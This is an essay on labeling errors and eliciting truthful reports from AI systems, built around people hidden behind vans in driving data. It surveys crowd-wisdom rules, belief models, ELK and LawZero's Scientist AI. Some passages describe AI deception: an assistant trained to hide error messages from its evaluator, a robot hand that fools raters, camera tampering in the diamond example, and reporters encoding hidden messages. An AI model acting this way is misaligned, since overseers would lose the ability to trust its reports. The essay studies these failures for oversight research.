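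A project can also avoid the problem by recording which annotators saw the lidar data and treating their labels separately. In 1,000 gold frames, about 54 would have five "no person" labels and one "person" label from an annotator who saw the lidar data. About 34 of those frames would contain a person, which is enough to show that the lone label deserves attention.

### The surprisingly popular answer

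Sometimes nobody knows which labelers are better informed. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Their rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know Philadelphia is a large and historic city. The minority who say no probably know the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% say yes given that it isn't. People who are unsure whether it is the capital will predict a share between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, so "yes" is less popular than predicted and "no" is more popular than predicted, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

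Asking people how confident they are is not enough to correct a shared mistake. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions, modeled on whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is not) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). Ideal respondents would give the same votes with the same confidence on both, although the correct answers differ.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
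|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes voters' confidence in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| No voters' confidence in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Share of yes votes that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Share of yes votes that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

Only the predictions distinguish the two questions, because they reflect what respondents know about how people would vote if the other answer were correct. The votes don't contain this information.

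The proof for two answers is short. Let p be the share of people who vote for the correct answer, and let q be the share who would vote for that answer if it were wrong. If votes carry any information about the truth, p is larger than q. A respondent who thinks the correct answer has probability w predicts a share of

w p + (1 − w) q

This is below p unless w is 1, so the average prediction for the correct answer is too low whenever anyone has doubts.

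The proof assumes very many respondents who receive independent pieces of evidence, know how common each piece would be under either answer, and reason correctly from their evidence. People don't have to meet this standard exactly, since the rule still works if they predict the vote only for the answer they think more likely. If some give up and predict an even split, the result moves towards the ordinary majority.

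With more than two answers, several can be more popular than predicted, and the simple rule no longer points to one of them. Prelec and colleagues extend it under further assumptions. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, offer an alternative that works for any fixed number of answers. They ask people for probabilities and ask some of them to predict the average probability. In the Philadelphia example, let a be the average probability of "yes" if Philadelphia is the capital and b the average if it isn't. A yes voter, who thinks "yes" has probability 2/3, predicts an average of 0.595. A no voter, who gives it 1/6, predicts 0.524. This gives two equations:

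(2/3) a + (1/3) b = 0.595 and (1/6) a + (5/6) b = 0.524

The solution is a = 0.64 and b = 0.50. The actual average is 0.50, so the answer is "no".

### Tests of the surprisingly popular rule

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge, where respondents mostly predicted nearly even splits, which gave the rule little information.

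The choice of questions probably favored the rule. Every question about a capital named the state's largest city, which people often mistake for the capital, and the majority had been wrong on about half of the general-knowledge questions in a pilot. Labelers looking at ordinary street scenes would be right far more often, leaving fewer errors to correct.

Two of the tests used pictures. In one, 25 dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and biopsies provided the correct answers. The rule agreed with the biopsies better than majority vote did. In the other, respondents judged whether artworks were worth more than $30,000. Most knew that expensive works are rare, so they tended to guess low. The average professional had a 30% chance of calling a $100,000 work expensive, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule corrected this bias by accepting "expensive"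 with about 25% of the votes. Labelers who know that most roads are empty may have a similar bias against reporting a person when they are unsure they see one.

Results for future events have been weaker. In *Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games*, Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018) reported that the rule beat every alternative they tried on a season of American football. In a corrigendum, Lee and colleagues traced part of its success to a coding error. The rule had predicted 170 of 256 games correctly, not 174, which they describe as slightly below the majority choice of the same self-described experts.

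In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) ran three further tests and registered their plans in advance. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Events | Respondents | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9 | 51.4 |
| 216 football games | Best scorers on a knowledge test | 59.0 | 60.2 |
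| 110 US elections | All online workers | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| 110 US elections | Self-described experts | 77.3 | 71.8 |
| 110 US elections | Best scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6 | 82.7 |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly members of fan forums | 65.9 | 67.3 |

The rule did best among people who had shown they knew the subject, but its largest lead there was only three and a half elections. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, which uses polls and past results, beat the rule in all three tests. Using other evidence helped more than asking the crowd a second question.

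Chen and colleagues tested their method against the rule and majority vote in an experiment on price ranges for NFTs, a type of digital collectible. Their method was more accurate than both.

A further difficulty with AI labelers is obtaining their predictions about each other. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) calculates these predictions from how often language models' answers coincide across many questions. It shows that, under its assumptions, the rule then favors the correct answer by no more than majority vote does, on average. The paper attributes this to language models having weaker systematic biases than human crowds, which is hard to reconcile with the strongly correlated errors that Kohli and others measured. A simpler explanation is that predictions calculated from the models' answers add no knowledge of how the models would answer if the truth were different.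 *Machine Truth Serum* (Luo and Liu, 2019), which adapts the same idea to trained classifiers, did beat majority vote on real datasets.

### When nobody knows the answer

The rule can work for the person behind the van only if some labelers have evidence about that person. Suppose one labeler in ten sees the lidar data, and all labelers know this and how often vans hide people. In frames whose image shows nobody, 18.5% of labels will be "person" if someone is hidden, but labelers will predict 10.7% on average. If nobody is there, 9.5% of labels will be "person", and labelers will predict 10.2%. With enough labelers, the rule gives the right answer in both cases, even though more than four fifths of the labels are "no person" when someone is hidden.

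Real panels are too small to show such fine differences reliably. In a panel of ten with one informed labeler, the rule selects "person" whenever at least two of the labels are "person", which happens on 59% of the frames with a hidden person but also on 24% of the empty ones. The informed labeler, who saw the lidar, would alone have found 95% of the hidden people, with false alarms on 5% of the empty frames, so knowing who saw the lidar is much more useful than applying the rule.

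If none of the ten labelers sees the lidar, the expected share of "person" labels is 10% whether or not someone is hidden, and labelers will predict 10%. On 26% of frames, two or more labelers will still choose "person" by mistake and make it surprisingly popular, but this happens equally often whether or not someone is hidden. Chen and colleagues' method also fails here because it assumes that most people's evidence is nearly independent given the true state. They warn that this assumption is unrealistic when everyone relies on the same few news sources, and labelers who all look at one image are a more extreme case.

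Prelec and colleagues claim only that their rule finds the best answer given the evidence respondents have. They suggest adding "given current evidence" to a question to make this limit explicit. With that wording, "no person" is the correct answer for every frame in which the van hides someone.

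## Inferring beliefs from what labelers could see

A labeler who enters "no person" for an image of a parked van has described the image correctly. The label misleads only when someone reads it as a statement about the space behind the van. Another possible remedy is to specify how a labeler forms a belief from a known view and then interpret the label as a report of that belief. The labeler's errors then follow from what the view leaves out, so nobody has to estimate them from disagreement among labelers.

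Researchers have developed this idea mostly for the related problem of inferring people's preferences from their actions, or from how they rate an AI system's behavior.

### Why better predictions do not reveal mistakes

Christiano, who later helped formulate the problem of training a reporter, imagines a computer with unlimited power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The computer can predict the person's actions perfectly, but to do better than the person, it must distinguish actions that serve the person's goals from mistakes, which the table does not mark. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

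A vision network that predicts labels perfectly is in the same position. Christiano expects simple error models to be good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one point to another. The example of the hidden person shows that a simple error model can fail even at part of that task.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone does not separate goals from biases. They describe a person as a goal combined with a planner, a procedure that turns goals into actions. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, restate the proof in one step. Any goal fits every observation if it is paired with a planner that ignores the goal and always produces the observed behavior. In a less contrived example, someone who pursues a goal perfectly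 acts exactly like someone who is perfectly bad at pursuing the opposite goal.

Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity alone cannot distinguish the true explanation from others that would lead to very bad decisions. The missing assumptions have to come from outside the observed behavior.

Labels have the same two ambiguities. The reversed goal corresponds to swapping the class names. The planner that ignores its goal corresponds to a labeler whose answers do not depend on the state, so they are compatible with any claim about it. The labelers' answers do not depend on the state in frames with a parked van.

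### Learning the biases instead of assuming them

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn people's biases from data. They simulated 12 agents moving through small grid worlds in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents gave in to nearby temptations, some planned only a few steps ahead, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. The network learned how an agent planned and then inferred the rewards from the agent's movements. The score was the reward an ideal planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

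The network averaged 89.5% when it was first trained on tasks with known rewards, which play the role of gold labels. The same network averaged 67.0% under the assumption that agents were perfectly rational, and 79.7% under the assumption that they were rational apart from random noise. Shah and colleagues also tried learning without known rewards, starting from a network trained to plan perfectly. This scored 85.0% when the planner and rewards were trained alternately and 86.4% when they were trained together. Without that starting point, both versions scored below 3% on the same data, so the improvement came from the assumption that agents are nearly rational.

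The learned planner lost some performance because a neural network only approximates planning. For a perfectly rational agent, an exact planner scored 98.1% and the learned one about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. Their own figures support this less clearly, since the exact planner averaged only 71.9% over all 12 agents. No people took part in these tests.

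If nobody can learn the error model perfectly, it matters how much a small mistake in it distorts what is inferred. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study the worst case in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They prove that, for tasks with continuous actions, a person's behavior can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still lead to a squared error in the inferred rewards that is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

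The second answer is more encouraging. If θ* stands for the true reward parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones, then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average of KL( true behavior ‖ assumed behavior )

so the error shrinks as the model of the person improves. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action responds to the rewards. The bound requires this response to have a regular shape (strong log-concavity), and Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task where it does not. They also tested the relationship on a game in which players land a spacecraft. Ten people played, and many crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the assumed model moved from perfect play towards a model fitted to these players, the error in the inferred landing position fell.

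However, Hong and colleagues assume that a correct model of the person would leave only one possible answer. The equivalent assumption fails in the running example, where the labels fit many different numbers of hidden people.

### Beliefs about what happened

What we can infer from someone's behavior depends on what they knew. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who walks to a café that has already closed. A program would infer that the person wanted a walk if it assumes they knew the café was closed, but that they wanted a drink if it models their false belief that it was open.

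*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of an AI system's behavior and training favors what they prefer. In one example, an assistant that can suppress error messages installs software while an evaluator reads the log. When the log doesn't mention a package, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or failed and hid the error. If the evaluator considers hiding unlikely, a log that omits the package looks better than one that shows an error, and training teaches the assistant to hide its failures.

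To correct for this, Lang and colleagues describe the evaluator by a table B. Its entry B(s | o) is the probability that the evaluator assigns to the sequence of events s after making the observation o. If G(s) is the real value of those events to the evaluator, the apparent value of an observation is

V(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s)

and the evaluator prefers o to o′ with probability σ(β(V(o) − V(o′))), where σ is the S-shaped function from GLAD and β measures how consistently the evaluator chooses. Enough comparisons reveal all the differences in V. Whether they also reveal G depends on B.

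For example, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. Suppose the evaluator considers both equally likely. Values of 6 for success with messages on and 4 for success with messages off give an average of 5, but so do values of 1 and 9. No comparison distinguishes the two pairs of values, and a system that adopted the second pair would learn to switch the messages off. Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, the feedback determines G up to a constant and up to any change that averages to zero under every belief the evaluator might form, provided the change could come from rewards for individual states.

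Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small settings with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training led to a suboptimal action in all four, while training that accounted for those beliefs led to the best action in three. The feedback contained too little information in the fourth setting. It also contained too little in one of the three successful settings, and they attribute that success to luck.

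Lang and colleagues also prove that small errors in B cause only small errors in G when no ambiguity remains. But they suggest modeling beliefs about the few features that matter to evaluators, because real evaluators do not assign probabilities to complete sequences of events.

### The robot hand and the ball

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop that suggestion. They begin with a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared, from the camera's position, to be holding it. The evaluators gave these videos good ratings, which rewarded the wrong behavior.

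Lang and Forré's model has three parts. For each behavior ξ, λ(ξ) lists how strongly each feature is actually present. For each observation o, the feature belief function ε(o) lists how strongly the evaluator believes each feature to be present. R lists how much the evaluator values each feature. Then

rating of o = Σ_f ε_f(o) R_f

true value of ξ = Σ_f λ_f(ξ) R_f

The same values R appear in both lines, so if we know ε, we can infer R from the ratings and apply it to what actually happened.

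An example has two features, "the hand grasps the ball" and "the hand is only in front of the ball", and two videos of a hand that never touches the ball.

| Video | What happened (grasp, in front) | What the evaluator believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the front | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| From the side | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

Without a belief model, we would infer from the first rating that holding the hand in front of the ball is worth 1. With a belief model, we infer instead that a grasp is worth 1, because that is what the evaluator thought was happening. We learn the value of holding the hand in front of the ball only from the second rating, which implies that it is worth 0. The first video shows no grasp, only a hand in front of the ball, so the true value of its behavior is 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, although the evaluator rated it 1.

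If only the first video existed, the value of a hand in front of the ball could be anything. In general, a change R′ in the values is invisible to the feedback if

Σ_f ε_f(o) R′_f = 0 for every observation o

The remaining ambiguity consists of all the differences that such invisible changes make to the true values of possible behaviors. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when these changes make no difference to those values. A model is complete if the features of every possible behavior can be written as a weighted sum, possibly with negative weights, of the beliefs that evaluators form about the examples they see. With the side view, the belief model in the robot example meets this condition.

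Their example with computer code shows that, to meet this requirement, evaluators have to recognize each kind of problem sometimes, but not every time. An evaluator rates four pieces of code and overlooks a security flaw in one of them. Because the evaluator never believes that a flaw is present, the ratings don't rule out that the evaluator likes flaws, and a system trained on them might produce more. Adding one piece of code in which the evaluator does notice a flaw makes the model complete. Suppose the evaluator gives flawless, valid code a 2 and the same kind of code with a noticed flaw a −3. A flaw then lowers the rating by 5 points, so the code with the overlooked flaw should get a −3 instead of the 2 it received.

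### Covering an unknown belief model

Nobody can write down the exact features a person uses, so Lang and Forré require only a belief model that covers the person's own. One belief model covers another if, for any values in the second, the first has values that produce the same ratings and the same true values of all behaviors. A covering model may contain many extra features, and its ambiguity is at least as large as that of the model it covers. If the covering model is still complete, any of its values that reproduce the ratings also give the true value of every behavior.

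A hand and a button on a grid of four squares illustrate this. The evaluator looks along the grid from below and cannot distinguish an arrangement from its mirror image. A model that gives every arrangement its own value covers the evaluator's model but leaves an ambiguity, because rewards of +1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 for pressing in its mirror image cancel out in every rating. Assuming that mirrored arrangements are worth the same removes the ambiguity. The resulting smaller model still covers an evaluator who does not care about orientation.

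For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose using the internal activations of a large AI model as the features. A linear function learns to predict the ratings from the activations the model produces when it is given only what the evaluator saw. The same function then scores the activations the model produces from the full record of what happened. When the evaluator merely lacks some information, one AI model can produce both sets of activations.

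When evaluators overlook or misunderstand something that they can see, the AI model has to make the same mistake during the first stage. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, since an AI model that imitates a person's answers may not represent the person's beliefs internally. The paper is theoretical and tests none of these ideas.

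### From values to states

Both methods take evaluators' beliefs as given and infer their values. Perception training has to infer the state instead, so the known and unknown quantities are reversed.

| Quantity | Inferring values | Inferring the state |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Taken from the full record | Unknown |
| What the person believed | Given by the belief model | Estimated from the view and the labels |
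| How the belief leads to an answer | Unknown, because it depends on the person's values | Mostly known, because labelers report what they believe, with some slips |

The correction for the robot hand worked because λ recorded that the hand had not grasped the ball. In perception, that record is missing, so even a perfect belief model cannot tell apart two frames with identical images, one with a person behind the van and one without.

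A model of the view can still improve on Dawid–Skene. If a parked van appears in 20% of all frames, whether or not a person is present, and hides anyone who is there, then 6 of every 20 frames with a van contain a hidden person. A view model that includes the camera's position can predict that labelers cannot see behind the van. They label these frames "no person" 90% of the time whether or not someone is hidden, so each such label leaves the odds of a person unchanged (0.9/0.9 = 1). In frames without a van, a "no person" label divides the odds by nine.

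| Frames | Share of all frames | Chance of a person before labeling | Chance after five "no person" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No van | 80% | 30% | 1 in 138,000 |
| Van | 20% | 30% | 30% |

Without the view model, the best estimate for any frame with five "no person" labels was 7.9%. The view model separates frames where those labels are conclusive from frames where they are uninformative.

However, the labels do not supply the 30% figure for frames with a van. In Lang and Forré's terms, the number of hidden people is invisible to the feedback. An engineer could assume that people are as common near vans as elsewhere and use the 30% figure from the other frames. This resembles the assumption that mirrored arrangements are worth the same, and it is correct in this example. But if people often climbed out of parked vans, the true figure might be 50%, and the labels would be the same. Engineers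 can measure the true figure with lidar or later video, using the view model to find which frames to check.

Even the correct percentage does not show which 6 frames in 20 contain a hidden person. A planner that must cover 90% of the probability would have to prepare for a person at every van, although no one is there in 70% of the frames. That is safer than assuming no one is ever there, but the car would slow down far more often than necessary.

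A view model does more harm when it overestimates what labelers can see than when it underestimates it. Treating a visible stretch of road as hidden throws away useful labels, while overestimating what labelers can see creates false confidence. Suppose labelers mark 10% of the people behind vans, but the model uses a rate of 20%. Every "no person" label then multiplies the odds of a person by 0.8/0.9. This error alone lowers the estimated chance of a person from 30% to 19% after five such labels and to 12% after ten.

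The view model can determine from geometry alone that a van blocks the camera. To predict whether labelers will notice a shoe under the van, or recognize it as a sign that someone is standing there, it must also model human attention and knowledge. Christiano considers this kind of error model hard to write down.

Developers can use a view model to leave uninformative labels out of training. The network would then no longer learn to output "no person" when the lidar data shows someone behind a van. But the remaining labels come from frames where anyone present is visible in the image. A network that ignores the lidar fits those labels as well as one that uses it, so training on them could still produce either a human simulator or a direct translator.

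## Does a label model make perception report the truth?

Labeling errors can determine whether training produces a human simulator or a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) at the Alignment Research Center in 2021, and noted that systematic labeling errors favor the human simulator. A label model is meant to account for these errors. In the running example, it removes the human simulator's advantage only if its error rates can vary with the image, and even then neither reporter has an advantage.

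### The diamond in the vault

The main example in the ELK report is an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes video of the vault and a proposed series of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. A search then picks actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of those actions could swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good. A predictor that forecasts such footage correctly must have taken the swap or tampering into account, so that information is somewhere in its internal state.

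The reporter is a second output attached to the predictor, and it answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on scenes simple enough for them to be confident of the answer. They hope it will also answer correctly when they can't tell what happened.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* explains that a human simulator works out answers from the observations much as a person would, without using what the predictor has inferred. It need not be optimizing for anyone's approval.

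People who are shown more sensor data may still know less about a scene than the AI system does. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe a drone that streams its camera and lidar data to a person. The person receives all the lidar points but can't interpret them, so the drone's AI system may estimate the shape and distance of nearby objects much more accurately than the person can.

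### Errors that a reporter can copy

Random labeling errors raise the loss of the human simulator and the direct translator equally, because neither can predict them. Systematic errors depend on what the labeler saw, so the human simulator can reproduce them and get a lower loss than the direct translator. On frames with a hidden person, nine labels in ten are "no person", and a reporter that answers "person" is penalized for each of those nine. Christiano and colleagues conclude that, in a sense, the direct translator requires labels with no systematic error.

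The same conclusion follows from definitions by Friedl and colleagues, who call a system robustly capable if it achieves the best possible expected training score under every change to its environment. The score can depend only on what the evaluator observes. Wherever the evaluator rewards a false answer, an honest system scores lower than one that gives it, so the honest system is not robustly capable.

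### Adding a label model

Suppose the network outputs a hidden class, and a confusion matrix turns that class into a prediction of the label, as in the crowd layer. If the hidden class follows the labelers' belief, each label differs from it with a probability of 0.1. The average loss per label, in bits, is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47

If the hidden class follows the state, labels on empty frames still cost 0.47 bits each. On frames with a person, the matrix can offer only one hit rate for visible and hidden people together. The best choice is 74%, which costs 0.83 bits per label. The overall average is

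0.3 × 0.83 + 0.7 × 0.47 = 0.58

The difference of 0.11 bits is small for one label, but after 1,000 labels, the explanation based on belief makes the data about 10³² times as probable as the explanation based on the state does.

The result depends on how much freedom the error model has:

| Error model | Loss if the hidden class follows the belief | Loss if it follows the state |
|---|---|---|
| One confusion matrix, fitted to the labels | 0.47 | 0.58 |
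| One confusion matrix, fixed at the labelers' true error rates | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Separate matrices for frames with and without a parked van | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| A matrix that can vary freely with the image | 0.47 | 0.47 |

In the second row, the network does better by treating hidden people as absent, even with the correct error rates, because labelers mark frames with hidden people as rarely as empty frames.

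In the last two rows, the labels stop being evidence against the state but don't become evidence for it. When a van blocks the view, the correct hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 10%, so the predicted label is the same whatever class the network outputs. The network's output on those frames depends on other things, such as its starting weights and any penalties in the loss.

A stricter condition can rule out the annotators' belief without identifying the true state. If an engineer knows that 30% of frames contain a person, they can require the hidden class to match that figure. A network that follows the belief fails this condition because it marks only 24% of frames. But with separate matrices for van frames, the network can reach 30% by marking any 6 of every 20 van frames, whether or not those are the frames with someone behind the van.

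### What could break the tie

Simplicity is one possible tiebreaker. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, review evidence that neural networks tend to fit simple functions first, which could help a model ignore its labelers' errors. They add that some systematic errors are themselves simple rules that greatly reduce the loss, so training tends to favor fitting them. "Report what the image shows" is one such rule. Tracking the true state also requires the lidar and a second rule for when labelers can't see.

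The balance could change if the network already represents the state because it also forecasts sensor readings. It might then be easy to read the state from the network's internal activations. But the same network also has the image, so it might be just as easy to work out what the labelers believe.

The Center held a contest for ways to favor the direct translator and received 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas along with a counterexample to each:

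- **Penalize a reporter for using many of the predictor's activations.** Sometimes fewer activations are enough to determine what a person will believe than to determine what is true. For the van, the image alone gives the belief.
- **Require similar answers when the predictor's internal state is similar.** A human simulator's answer changes abruptly when a thief's screen goes up just too fast for the camera to catch. But if the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a small change to its state and a large change in the world.
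- **Reward answers that help a second AI system.** The reporter could use its answers to questions that people can't check as a code for passing on other information.

These counterexamples show that a method can fail, but they don't show that it usually will. Several also assume that simulating a human is much simpler than translating the predictor's state.

Another option is to make the hidden class explain a sensor reading as well as the labels. Suppose a second lidar unit, whose data the network does not receive, flags 95% of frames with a person and 2% of empty ones. If both the labelers and the lidar have fixed error rates, a hidden class that follows the true state fits the lidar flags better than one that follows the labelers' belief, by 0.22 bits per frame, but fits each label worse by 0.11 bits. The true state gives the better overall fit with one or two labels per frame, but the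 belief fits better with three or more, so adding labels would push such a model back towards the labelers' shared mistake.

Using separate labeler matrices for van frames removes that problem. The labels then fit both explanations equally well, and the lidar flags fit the state better. This works only because the lidar's error rates are fixed. If they could also vary freely with the image, the flags would fit both explanations equally well too.

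Gold labels have a similar effect. Suppose a network that follows the belief gives each hidden person a probability of 1%. A gold label on a frame with a hidden person then counts log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits against that network. If the engineer picks gold frames at random, the average is 0.4 bits per frame. With a single confusion matrix, a million ordinary labels count about 107,000 bits against the state, and it would take roughly 270,000 gold frames to outweigh them. With separate matrices, the ordinary labels favor neither the belief nor the state, so even one gold frame with a hidden person favors the state. A random sample of 49 frames has a 95% chance of including one. The network must still generalize from that frame to others like it instead of memorizing it.

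### How many errors are tolerable

Christiano and colleagues consider labeling errors less fundamental than the tie, and they suggest several ways to reduce or tolerate them. The simplest is to use a loss that penalizes an answer only when people judge it clearly worse than an alternative, rather than one that rewards an exact match with a human answer. An honest reporter is then not penalized when people are unsure.

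This doesn't help when labelers are confidently wrong, so they also propose training an AI critic to point out how a judgment could be mistaken. For the parked van, the critique could be that the image would look the same with someone behind it. Labelers might then decline to answer, which does no harm as long as enough confident answers remain. Christiano and colleagues think such care could reduce errors to about one in a billion. Existing datasets such as ImageNet have far higher error rates, although their labelers had no critic.

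A third suggestion is to reduce the amount of training data needed. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, and the error rate is well below 1 in 10,000, those examples will probably contain no errors. But some techniques for learning from fewer examples might make a human simulator the more likely result.

Projects could also save their most careful checking for the most influential examples. If a few wrong labels determine which reporter training produces, those labels must have an unusually large influence on its answers where the two reporters disagree. Engineers could look for such examples and relabel or remove them. This method suits rare errors, but in the running example hidden people are too common for any single frame to stand out.

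All of these replies are stronger if training already has some preference for the direct translator. We can measure that preference in bits, like the loss. Suppose training produces the direct translator unless the human simulator explains the labels better by more than 10,000 bits. With a single confusion matrix, the simulator's advantage in the running example reaches 10,000 bits after about 93,000 labels. If the van hid a person in only 0.1% of frames, with 30% of frames still containing someone, it would take about 4 million labels.

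### Why perfect labels are not enough

Without such a preference, the two reporters would have the same loss even if the labels were perfect. People can supply perfect labels only for situations they understand, and both reporters answer correctly in those situations. That is why Christiano and colleagues devote most of their report to this tie.

Friedl and colleagues prove a general version. No training strategy that depends only on a system's behavior, and doesn't favor some robustly capable systems over others, is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The theorem doesn't show how often such training would fail, and it doesn't cover strategies that examine how a system computes its answers.

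For practical use, Christiano and colleagues recommend training many reporters with different penalties and different sources of labels, including a small set of very careful labels. If any reporter warns of tampering, people should treat the proposed action as a problem, because nothing would lead a human simulator to raise an alarm that a person would not. This argument fails if training rewards reporters for alarming answers or for disagreeing with each other. For the van, the method also needs at least one reporter that uses the lidar.

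### A hidden truth behind every claim

LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal, has proposed a system called Scientist AI that distinguishes facts from reports in all of its training data (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*). Its central part is a predictor that receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor assigns a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

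The method first rewrites the training data, a step that Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. Measurements, the results of computations and proven theorems become factual statements. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. For example, putting "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025" before a web page's false claim that the Earth is accelerating upward produces a true record.

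For each record of the form "A wrote X", the system must include "X is true" among the hidden variables that might explain it. A second component, the Explainer, generates other explanations, such as the author's intentions. The predictor assigns a probability to each of these hidden statements, and training adjusts the probabilities according to how well the statements help explain the records. Users can later ask whether X is true instead of what someone would write about it.

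This resembles a label model in which "X is true" is the hidden class and "A wrote X" is the label. The important difference is that the hidden variables also have to fit each other and the direct measurements. A labeler's answer would enter the data as "Labeler 3 entered 'no person' for frame 17". The predictor might learn from other records that labelers saw only a still image and that vans are opaque. It could then discount the label without an engineer having to model what the labeler could see.

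All of this depends on whether the variable named "X is true" comes to represent the truth of X or what people believe about X. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, training will usually favor explanations based on facts because they are more compact. One fact about a chemical compound can explain what many authors write about it in many languages, as well as laboratory measurements. Facts also constrain one another, whereas records of two people's contradictory claims can both be accurate.

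Bengio and colleagues present this as a premise that needs testing. In the running example it could fail, because the annotators' belief explains the labels more compactly than the truth does. As with the second lidar unit, the outcome depends partly on how many observations bear on the fact itself compared with how many reports repeat the belief. They suggest checking, for example, whether the predictor's answers about a fact stay the same across paraphrases and translations, and whether those answers differ where they should from its answers about what people claim.

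### What LawZero proves

In their proofs, Bengio and colleagues compare the trained predictor with the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from the same prior assumptions and data. They assume that the predictor approaches the posterior on the questions it will face in use, and prove that unjustified confidence then becomes vanishingly rare. For instance, the share of questions to which the predictor assigns a probability of more than 95% while the posterior assigns less than 90% shrinks to zero as training continues.

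A further result is that, for statements that follow from the data, the predictor's outputs of "true", "false" and "unknown" approach those of a posterior based on unlimited data, given enough data and computation. This requires that the system can represent a correct causal model and that the data eventually reveal as much about that model as all observable facts together could.

The main safety theorem concerns predictors that would cause a specified serious harm despite a check on their outputs. It bounds the probability that training produces one by

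(largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss) × (most that training can multiply that share)

Bengio and colleagues argue that both factors are small, because such harm would require many coordinated errors and because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. They do not measure either factor.

None of these theorems guarantees that the posterior matches the world. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest if its answers are calibrated and don't serve any goal, and they accept that an honest answer can be wrong. They also acknowledge that "ELK is not fully resolved", because the network's internal activations might contain information that the network never expresses as statements.

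In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on an earlier version, Bengio (2025) said that in the worst case the system would withhold some of what it had worked out, but people could still trust its confident claims. He could not completely rule out that the meaning of a hidden variable might drift, and suggested checking it against an ordinary language model. That check could miss a drift from "X is true" to "people would say that X is true", because ordinary language models learn from what people write.

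Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers. The two are compatible because the impossibility theorem covers training that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable systems, while LawZero expects compactness to favor some over others. If it doesn't, the theorem still applies.

### A falsehood that every source repeats

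Suppose half of the claims on some subject are true and every source repeats all the true ones. Because of shared mistakes, every source also repeats 5% of the false ones. The probability that a unanimous claim is true is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 95%

however many sources there are. Unlike a label model that assumes independent errors, a good approximation to the posterior could stay at 95%, but only if the data included enough cases in which a measurement had exposed a unanimous mistake. Even then, it would give the same 95% to each unanimous claim, including the 1 in 21 that is false.

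Other evidence can sometimes show that a particular label is false. A system that had also learned what black-footed ferrets look like, and how rarely people see them, might treat ImageNet's "black-footed ferret" labels as unreliable. In such cases, the proposal has an advantage over a label model that uses only the labels.

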